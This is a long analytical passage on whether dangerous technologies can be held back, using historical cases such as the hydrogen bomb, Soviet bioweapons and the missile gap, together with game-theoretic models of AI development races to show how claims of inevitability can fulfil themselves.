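On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a "Super", a hydrogen bomb that could be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos.

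The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against a crash programme. Six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon, because it could only kill civilians on a vast scale. They hoped American restraint would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb evil "in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They pointed out that nobody could develop the bomb without testing it, and that other countries would detect a test.

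On 31 January 1950, President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In a meeting that lasted a few minutes, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. The Americans set off the first full-scale hydrogen device, about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

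American restraint alone probably would not have prevented a Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists had begun work before Truman decided, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design their bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or weakness. But Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, when it also mattered whether they would agree not to, and nobody tried Fermi and Rabi's plan for a joint pledge.

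Besides its ethical objections, the committee doubted that the Super would work, and it was right about the design that existed in 1949. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam didn't find a workable design until early 1951, after which Oppenheimer found the project "technically sweet" and his opposition faded. If Truman had taken the committee's advice and nobody had found the better design, historians might now say that the hydrogen bomb was never practical and that giving it up didn't show that a technology can be held back.

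Teller didn't get everything he wanted, either. Maas's list includes Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The plan never got past the design stage. The largest bomb anyone has tested, a Soviet one in 1961, had about a two-hundredth of that power. Competition made it very hard not to build some kind of hydrogen bomb, but it didn't push the builders to make the largest one they could imagine.

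The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse failure of restraint, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed a convention that banned developing, making or stockpiling them. The convention had no system of inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but secretly worked on weapons. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

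In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Korzekwa gives this as his best example of a government secretly doing what it knew others would condemn.

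Several people who worked in the programme later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. As far as anyone has shown, the United States kept its side of the agreement, but without inspections neither country could prove to the other that it was complying.

### Why there is no base rate

A reader might hope to use Maas's list to work out a base rate, the share of tempting technologies that people held back. That share could then be a starting estimate of how likely the next one is to be held back.

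Maas argues that any such count would be too low. People remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they turned down, which are recorded in footnotes, if at all. And when a government drops a promising weapon because of the danger, as nearly happened with the hydrogen bomb, later writers may wrongly assume that the weapon could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

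Maas's critics point to the opposite mistake, and the entry they doubt most is the electric car. Maas says that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and lost it because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that the batteries were poor. Electric cars started to compete again only after lithium-ion batteries, which nobody had in 1910, had improved several times over from those of the early 1990s.

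Defenders of the example reply that taste and engineering can't be fully separated. They argue that electric cars seemed feminine partly because they suited short trips and didn't need a hand crank, and that if more men had bought them, makers would have spent more on batteries. Investment does improve a technology, but the electric starter removed the need for a crank in petrol cars after 1912, and petrol cars had a much longer range. The critics have the stronger argument, and if they are right, the electric car lost a competition and nobody held it back.

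So the list leaves out some cases, which makes the count too low, and wrongly includes others, which makes it too high. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The Soviet programme adds a further problem, because for more than a decade an honest researcher would have counted biological weapons as a technology that had been held back.

Even a perfect list of restrained technologies wouldn't show how often restraint happens, because that also depends on how many tempting technologies people seriously considered. If all 160 of Maas's cases were genuine, the share held back would be 40% if people had considered 400 such technologies, but only 1% if they had considered 16,000. Maas collected only cases of restraint, just as Ogburn and Thomas collected only duplicate inventions, and nobody has a list of the rest.

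The result also depends on what one counts. On Bleek's figures, about 68% of the countries that explored nuclear weapons never got them, and neither did about 40% of those that started a programme. If one counts technologies instead, restraint failed completely, because somebody built the bomb. The country figures help in judging whether a particular country can stay out, but the technology count is more relevant to someone who worries about the first dangerous machine of its kind.

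Many of Maas's examples involve only one or two countries. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's bomb, for instance, but didn't delay the bomb elsewhere. To show that restraint delays a technology worldwide, researchers would have to track each technology across all the countries that could have built it, and they haven't done this for most of the technologies on Maas's list.

The cases can refute general claims. According to Asterisk, Sam Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer in 2019, saying that "technology happens because it is possible". If that means that being possible is enough for a technology to happen, one good counterexample disproves it, and human cloning is one so far. Healey's rule about countries and the bomb has perhaps twenty exceptions by now. Experts who call a technology inevitable can be wrong even when nearly all of them agree, as they did in the early 1960s about the spread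 of the bomb.

The narrower claim holds up much better. Where a government expected a decisive weapon and feared that its rival would get there first, as in 1950, it went ahead. Most countries that gave up the bomb had an ally's protection instead. None of these cases involved a technology that would have made its owner vastly richer, either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which two of Mechanize's founders wrote before they started the company, looked for technologies that could raise output tenfold and found hardly any besides early farming and the machines of the industrial revolution. It found no convincing evidence that regulation could have done more than delay those. But having so few comparable cases weakens the arguments on both sides, and a couple of episodes, one of them prehistoric, can't establish that nobody could ever refuse such a technology.

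### What carries over to AI

Maas doesn't think his cases make restraint on AI likely. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he lists conditions that seem to have helped individual actors hold back on their own: the technology needed a long series of steps with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked the idea. He judges all of these to be weaker or absent for AI.

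Developers of the nuclear aircraft faced a fifteen-year wait to find out whether the effort was worthwhile, and a single official could cancel the project. AI companies don't face such a wait, because they can sell each new model while they work on the next. No single official could cancel the field either, because tens of firms and countries are working on it, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out in its comparison with nuclear weapons.

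Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives two reasons why the nuclear comparison is difficult. AI isn't itself a weapon, since most of its uses are likely to be commercial, and it is less "excludable", meaning it's harder to keep from others. Robichaud is more hopeful because he thinks computing power could play the role that uranium and plutonium play for the bomb, as the most capable models need large clusters of machines that outsiders can find. Korzekwa agrees that easily tracked equipment would help, but warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

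Korzekwa also raises the problem that partial restraint may not be enough for AI, even if it has worked for other technologies. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. Having nine nuclear-armed states instead of twenty-five is also a success. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, a ban that stopped every developer but one would still have failed.

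## How can a claim of inevitability make itself true?

Suppose a ban works only if it stops every developer. If each developer expects another to break the ban, and so breaks it first, the ban will fail. The prediction that nobody could stop them all would then come true, even if they would all have obeyed the ban had they trusted each other to do so.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), and illustrated it with an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, and people queue to withdraw their savings. The queue frightens more depositors into doing the same, and the rumour comes true because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

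Merton's definition requires that a self-fulfilling prophecy begin as "a false definition of the situation". If the bank had already lost its depositors' money on bad loans, the rumour would have been correct, and the run would only have hastened the collapse.

The definition is harder to apply to a forecast. "The bank is insolvent" was plainly false on Wednesday morning, but nobody can check "somebody will build this by 2035" on the day it is made. To fit the definition, the forecast must be one that would have been false if people hadn't believed it. To show that a claim of inevitability fulfilled itself, a critic therefore needs evidence that people acted on it and that the technology would otherwise have come later or not at all.

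Economists have argued over whether currency crises are self-fulfilling in the same way. Speculators sell a currency because they expect its value to fall, and the selling can make it fall. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) cites Maurice Obstfeld, who showed how such a crisis could be purely self-fulfilling, and Paul Krugman, who thought the crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence for this than some researchers claimed. A government with weak finances might have had to devalue anyway.

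In one of Merton's cases, white trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that these workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers did take jobs from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists could then point to real strikebreakers as proof, a trap Merton called a "reign of error". He reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, which is a rough test of whether exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

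The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. In the myth, an oracle warns King Laius that his son will kill him. Laius has the baby abandoned, so Oedipus grows up without knowing his father and later kills him in a quarrel, thinking he is a stranger. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Popper's term as a new name for Merton's idea, but Popper also meant it to cover predictions that prevent what they predict, which Merton mentioned only in a footnote, as "suicidal" prophecies.

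Laius helped to cause his own death by trying to avoid it. In Merton's similar example, two nations become convinced that war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their stockpiles grow until they go to war. A company that builds a dangerous technology to keep it out of a rival's hands runs the same risk, since the rival may see the company as just another competitor.

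### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast from a respected source would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the favourite or to the underdog. All three asked whether a forecaster could publish a number, let everybody react to it, and still be right.

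At least one forecast must confirm itself if the outcome always lies within fixed limits and people react continuously, meaning that a slightly different forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument can be drawn on a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the outcome it causes runs up the side. The diagonal shows where forecast and outcome are equal. People's reactions form an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so the line must touch the diagonal somewhere. Any forecast where the two lines meet confirms itself.

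Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find that forecast, the forecaster would have to know exactly how people react to it, including how far they believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a fuller model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

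The share of developers who race may also not change continuously with the forecast. Suppose all developers would enter a race if the forecast share was below 50%, because the field would look open, but none would enter if it was 50% or higher. Then no forecast could come true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the theorem rarely applies for reasons like this. With five developers, for example, the share who race can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

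These objections are serious for anyone who hopes to publish accurate forecasts. They matter less here, because a claim of inevitability can influence what people do without being exactly right. It matters more that the line may touch the diagonal in several places.

### One group of developers, two futures

Suppose each developer will race only if it expects more than a certain share of developers to race. A few would race almost regardless and a few hardly ever, but most have thresholds near the middle. If *p* is the share that a trusted forecaster announces, a formula with this shape for the share who then race is

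f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The forecast is self-confirming when f(p) = p, which happens at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the forecaster announces that 60% will race, about 65% do, because f(0.6) = 3 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.216 ≈ 0.65. If the forecaster then announces 65%, about 72% race. Here is what happens when each result becomes the next forecast, starting from 60% and from 40%.

| Round | Share who race after a first forecast of 60% | Share who race after a first forecast of 40% |
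|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Both columns have the same developers with the same thresholds, and only the first forecast differs. A forecaster who started at 60% would see more racing than expected every time and would probably conclude that the early forecasts had been too low, while one who started at 40% would see less and probably conclude that they had been alarmist.

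A forecaster who announced either 100% or 0% at the start would have been exactly right. A forecast of 50% would also have been right, but it is unstable because a small error grows by about half each round.

A forecast that comes true does not show that the outcome was inevitable. A forecaster who says an AI race is 100% certain will see the same result whether the forecast caused the race or all the developers would have raced anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about computer models that influence the people they make predictions about. Once such a model has stabilized, the data it produces give no reason to doubt it, which they compare to an echo chamber. Only evidence of what happens under a different forecast, or among people who never heard this one, could show which explanation is right.

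The formula is invented and assumes that developers copy one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and his example is a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. If developers were hermits, a forecast of heavy racing would discourage them from racing. He also found that when nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a public prediction come true even if nobody could have made a correct one in private. On this account, when a famous laboratory head makes a prediction, the reputation of the speaker may matter more than the evidence.

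### Three games

Whether a developer behaves like a tracker or a hermit depends partly on what it stands to gain. In the example below, two developers each choose to race or hold back without seeing the other's choice, and *p* is now the probability that one developer assigns to the other racing. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| Game | Both hold back | You hold back, rival races | You race, rival holds back | Both race | Racing is better for you when |
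|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | p is above 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | always |
| Disaster game | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | p is below 1/2 |

Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average in all three games. Racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* in the assurance game; 5 − 3*p* in the prisoner's dilemma; and 5 − 6*p* in the disaster game. The last column comes from comparing these averages. Suppose a widely repeated claim that nobody can stop the technology raises each developer's estimate of *p* from 20% to 60%.

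In the assurance game, the claim is self-fulfilling. When each side sees a 20% chance that the other will race, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. If the claim raises both estimates to 60%, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 2.4, so both race, and each gets 2 instead of 4. This fits Merton's definition because neither would have raced without the claim. Reassurance can also be self-fulfilling if it brings both estimates back below a third.

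In the prisoner's dilemma, racing was already better at 20%, by 4.4 to 3.2, so the developers would have raced even without the claim. Persuading them to trust each other wouldn't stop them. That would take an enforceable agreement, or something else that changed the payoffs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the view that countries should race, then reject that view. They allow that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does. In a prisoner's dilemma neither point would matter, because racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does. Their case therefore depends on their other argument, that racing harms even the likely winner far more than its supporters admit, partly because it raises the risk of a preventive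 war or of AI that escapes human control.

In the disaster game, claiming that a race is inevitable can prevent it. If each side thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will race, racing is worth 3.8 and holding back 3.2, so both race and both suffer the disaster. If the claim raises that estimate to 60%, racing is worth 1.4 and holding back 1.6, so both hold back.

Both developers hold back only if both believe the claim. If only one believes it, that developer holds back while the other races and collects 5, and "somebody will build it" comes true. Each developer therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, and calling the technology inevitable is an easy way to try.

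### A claim that nobody believes

In explaining bank runs, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) describes a rumour of coming withdrawals too large for the bank to pay. Even a depositor who knows the bank is sound should join the queue if she expects the others to.

A claim of inevitability can make itself true in the same way even if nobody believes it. Suppose both developers in the assurance game privately think the claim is false, but each sees a 40% chance that the other believes it and will race. That is above the one-third threshold, so both race. To avoid this, each would have to know that the other prefers restraint, that the other knows the same about it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

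Public statements can create common knowledge because everyone in the audience can see that everyone else heard them. So a speech claiming that nobody can stop AI may have more effect than telling each listener the same thing privately.

Public reassurance is harder to believe. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to get. Statements like these can help, but a developer that secretly intends to race would have a reason to say the same thing, because in the assurance game it gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back.

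*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with that exchange and presents a model in which trust decides the outcome. Two firms push a technology forward, and each can stop for good at any time. The further the leader goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, the race ends by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

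In one version of the model, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone). When trust is middling, there are equilibria in which they stop immediately and others in which they race to disaster. When trust is high, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely.

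Two rational firms can therefore ruin themselves by misjudging each other. "China will never stop" and "the Americans will never stop" are claims about whether the other side can be trusted to stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

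### What models of AI races assume

In one of the first formal models of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, no team can choose to stay out. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team chooses only how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest combined score for ability and speed wins. Safety is the winner's chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes "enmity", how much a team minds a rival winning safely, which ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

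Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.2 on the safety scale. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just under *s* − 0.2. It will want to if *s* − 0.2 is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety at or below 0.2/*e*. With enmity of 0.4, safety is 50%. With enmity of 1, safety is 20% and the chance of disaster is 80%. A team that comes to see its rival as an unacceptable winner can make everyone less safe, even if nobody's abilities have changed.

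*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing the same resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed. In both models, teams choose only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the race as a series of rounds in which two developers choose between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work. Each developer's strategy can therefore depend on what its rival did before. Fernández Domingos and Han put a similar choice to human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In an earlier version of the model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that cuts corners, which would suit a faulty product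 better than a disaster that harms everybody.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because a disaster would harm all players, the harm cancels out of their calculations, and the fear of coming second drives them to race. But the harm cancels out only if it is equally likely whether or not a country races. If one country's decision to race makes disaster more likely, the added risk counts against racing. A model that omits this added risk assumes from the start that one country's choice doesn't affect whether the disaster happens.

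*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of when restraint is possible. In its model, two firms can each change speed at any time, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. While the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's.

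The result depends on two cutoffs. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each loses half of its net profit growth of 1, or 0.5. If only one firm slows, it loses half of the 2 it gains from its own progress, or 1, because its rival's progress still hurts it just as much. The firm compares its loss in each case with the rate at which racing risks disaster.

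- Below 0.5, slowing down isn't worth it even if both firms do it, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. A claim that the firms will race is true, but it isn't self-fulfilling.
- Between 0.5 and 1, slowing down is worth it together but not alone. Racing and restraint are both equilibria, and both firms prefer restraint. Here the claim can fulfil itself.
- Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. The belief that the rival will always race can no longer hold the race together.

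Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival races whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, since a firm that hides its latest system can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The model has only two firms, and they care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier. But the model leaves out one real argument for building, which is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. In the model, their research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

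### How belief becomes action

In most of these models, a developer's belief affects only its own decision to race. A public claim of inevitability can also influence people outside the race, whose decisions change what the developers can do.

Investment is the simplest case. People who are sure a technology is coming want a share of it, and their money pays for chips and engineers. In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 10% yearly chance of success, the average wait was two years. If new money raises each developer's chance to 15%, the average wait falls to sixteen months. The belief could also change whether the technology arrives at all, if nobody could afford to finish the work without investors who were already convinced.

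Recruitment works in much the same way. Scientists with rare skills may take jobs they have doubts about because they think somebody else would take them anyway. If many do this, the project gets staff it could not otherwise have found, and each of them was wrong to think that refusals couldn't make a difference.

Rivals also plan around what they expect of each other. If a company believes its competitor will release a system next year, it may sign contracts for data centres and shorten its safety tests. The competitor sees the contracts and does the same. Both then find it harder to slow down because of the money they have spent, even if they later learn that the original belief was wrong.

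A claim that "everyone knows" the technology is unstoppable can silence doubters without changing their minds. Suppose six engineers in a team of ten would support a slower schedule, but each thinks that almost nobody else would. None of them wants to look naive, so they all stay quiet, and a new colleague reasonably concludes that the whole team favours speed.

Regulators can make a claim of inevitability true by giving up. Officials who think control is impossible have little reason to hire inspectors, track chips or negotiate with other countries. If they don't do these things, some years later they can't check whether anyone is keeping to an agreement, and control has become much harder. The same claim could instead frighten them into acting early, as Kennedy hoped when he warned about the spread of nuclear weapons.

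Merton thought that telling people the truth usually wouldn't be enough to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. He used bank deposits as an example. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended business in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance doesn't explain the whole drop, since many weak banks had already failed and the economy recovered. But it removed the reason to panic, because insured depositors get their money back even if everyone else rushes to withdraw theirs.

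The equivalent in the assurance game is to protect a developer that holds back while its rival races. If that developer gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner has promised to share its profits, the value of *p* above which racing is the better choice rises from one third to one half. If it gets 2, holding back is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does, so a claim of inevitability gives neither developer a reason to start racing.

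## What evidence is there that such claims have changed what people did?

In the models, a false belief that a rival will race can start a race. Historians can look for real cases, though they have to guess what people would have done without the belief. Two of the best-documented cases are the atomic bomb project of the Second World War and the American missile build-up around 1960. Both times, Americans feared that a dictatorship would get a decisive weapon first, but its leaders had decided against a rapid build-up.

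*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) uses the history of the atomic bomb and long-range missiles to warn people who worry about AI against assuming that a rival is racing them. It discusses Leo Szilárd, the physicist behind Einstein's 1939 letter, and Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mostly for the US Air Force. Fear of the enemy led both men to help with weapons programmes. Belfield argues that the main effect was to bring the weapons forward, by perhaps ten years for the bomb and five for the missiles. Both men later campaigned against nuclear weapons.

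### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had access to a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need. According to HistoryNet, Germany quickly rebuilt the plant after Allied attacks damaged it. If Germany had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940, it might have built a few plutonium bombs.

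In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor research in Chicago, warned that German atomic bombs could fall on America in 1943, a year before America expected to have its own. He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. The warning also helped his case for speeding up his own project.

That same month Germany's leaders decided against a large bomb programme. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. So two governments with much the same scientific knowledge made opposite decisions in the same summer. The United States also had the resources to risk on a project that might fail, which Germany lacked, so belief alone doesn't explain the difference.

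By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress toward a bomb. It could easily track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule it out. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that America was probably in a race. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientist leading the search for German nuclear research, studied papers found in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

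Work on the atomic bomb continued after it was clear that there was no race with Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos at that point. Robert Wilson, who led a division there, later said he couldn't understand why he hadn't left too, and that leaving wasn't an idea people were discussing. By then Japan had become another target. Officials also had to account for about $2 billion in spending, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

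Fear of Germany therefore better explains why the project started than why it continued. Even the start owed less to Einstein's letter than people often assume. The government's first grant was $6,000, and large-scale work began only after a British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though the British had also feared a German bomb.

Belfield thinks the scientists' fear brought the bomb forward by as much as a decade. In its peak year the project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and the Soviet Union needed the help of its spies to catch up in four years. But physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, and the Cold War would have given both sides a strong reason to pay for a bomb. Without that fear, the bomb would probably have arrived several years later, but ten years is close to a guess. Even a few years might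 have mattered, and Belfield wonders whether countries could have agreed on international control if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

Germany never built a bomb, so the prediction that it would was not self-fulfilling. But the British and American work prompted by that prediction gave the Soviet Union a reason to race. Stalin approved a small project during the war, partly because his spies had reported on this work, and made it an urgent priority only after Hiroshima. American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated a rival. As Houghton describes, they had judged Germany correctly in 1944 but expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came.

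### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

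By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compares the lowered forecast with the launcher count that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
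| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies had very little evidence about where the missiles were, and they reasoned that failing to see any did not mean there were none. Their one good clue was the number of Soviet tests. In November 1958 a panel of American missile experts expected 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not in a great hurry, but still thought 400 or 500 missiles might be ready by late 1962.

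People on both sides had reasons to encourage the error. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production to hide his weakness. The US Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy wanted an issue for his presidential campaign.

Satellite photographs largely settled the question in 1961. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still thought there were about 50, as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records. Belfield, following Ellsberg, writes that a 1961 American estimate put the number at exactly four. Four was correct, but the historian John Prados said at the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the number never appeared in any American estimate. With better evidence, the agencies also forecast better. In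 September 1961 they expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and there were 91.

The American build-up continued after the supposed missile gap had disappeared, which suggests that fear of the gap was not its only cause. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he and his deputy learned within about four weeks of taking office in January 1961 that the United States was well ahead. Within months, Congress had approved two increases that raised the defence budget by more than 15%. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) argues that the new administration kept the myth alive to justify them.

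Two days after the lower estimate came out, McNamara was drafting advice to Kennedy to buy still more missiles. The National Security Archive reproduces the draft as *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961). That November the United States already had 600 Minuteman ICBMs on order. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that McNamara wanted another 100 in the next budget and the Air Force wanted another 600. By September 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines, McNamara said in his San Francisco speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (1967).

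McNamara later explained the figure of 1,000 missiles in an interview for the National Security Archive. The force would take about seven years to build, so he had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by then. Because he didn't know what its leaders intended, he used the number they were capable of building, and they built fewer. Truman had also reasoned from Soviet capability when he asked only whether the Russians could make a hydrogen bomb.

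His account is probably too neat. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* shows that in December 1963 the plan was still for 1,200 missiles by 1969, down from an earlier 1,300. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought McNamara had picked "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" without being able to show that the country needed that many. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) quotes Bundy as adding that the Air Force had wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000.

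Eisenhower gave ICBM development top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the missile gap did not cause the United States to develop the missiles. The first American ICBM was ready for use in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Belfield's five-year figure is therefore more plausible for the size of the American force than for the invention of the ICBM. The false forecast helped create support for a large force, which the Air Force, Congress and caution then kept large.

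Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, concluded in 1968 that the estimates had contributed to the scare but not caused it. He blamed Sputnik, the Soviet tests and the way politicians compared the two countries' programmes in public. He had helped to write many of the estimates, so he had a reason to play down their influence, but he was right that Sputnik would have frightened Americans without them.

It is harder to tell whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, so the forecast of a large Soviet force came true nearly a decade late. McNamara thought that the American lead had provoked it. At a JFK Library forum, Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of nuclear strategy, said that McNamara may have been right but that others think the Soviet Union would have built the missiles anyway. The historian Tim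 Naftali said at the same forum that Khrushchev had decided in late 1959, before Kennedy's build-up, to put his military money into missiles that would take years to develop. This timing suggests that the American missiles made the Soviet build-up larger or faster but did not start it.

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, corrected the mistake by announcing publicly that America was ahead. Naftali thinks this pushed Khrushchev, who could no longer bluff about missiles, into the confrontations that led to the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers apparently never considered telling Khrushchev privately.

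### Moore's law as a timetable

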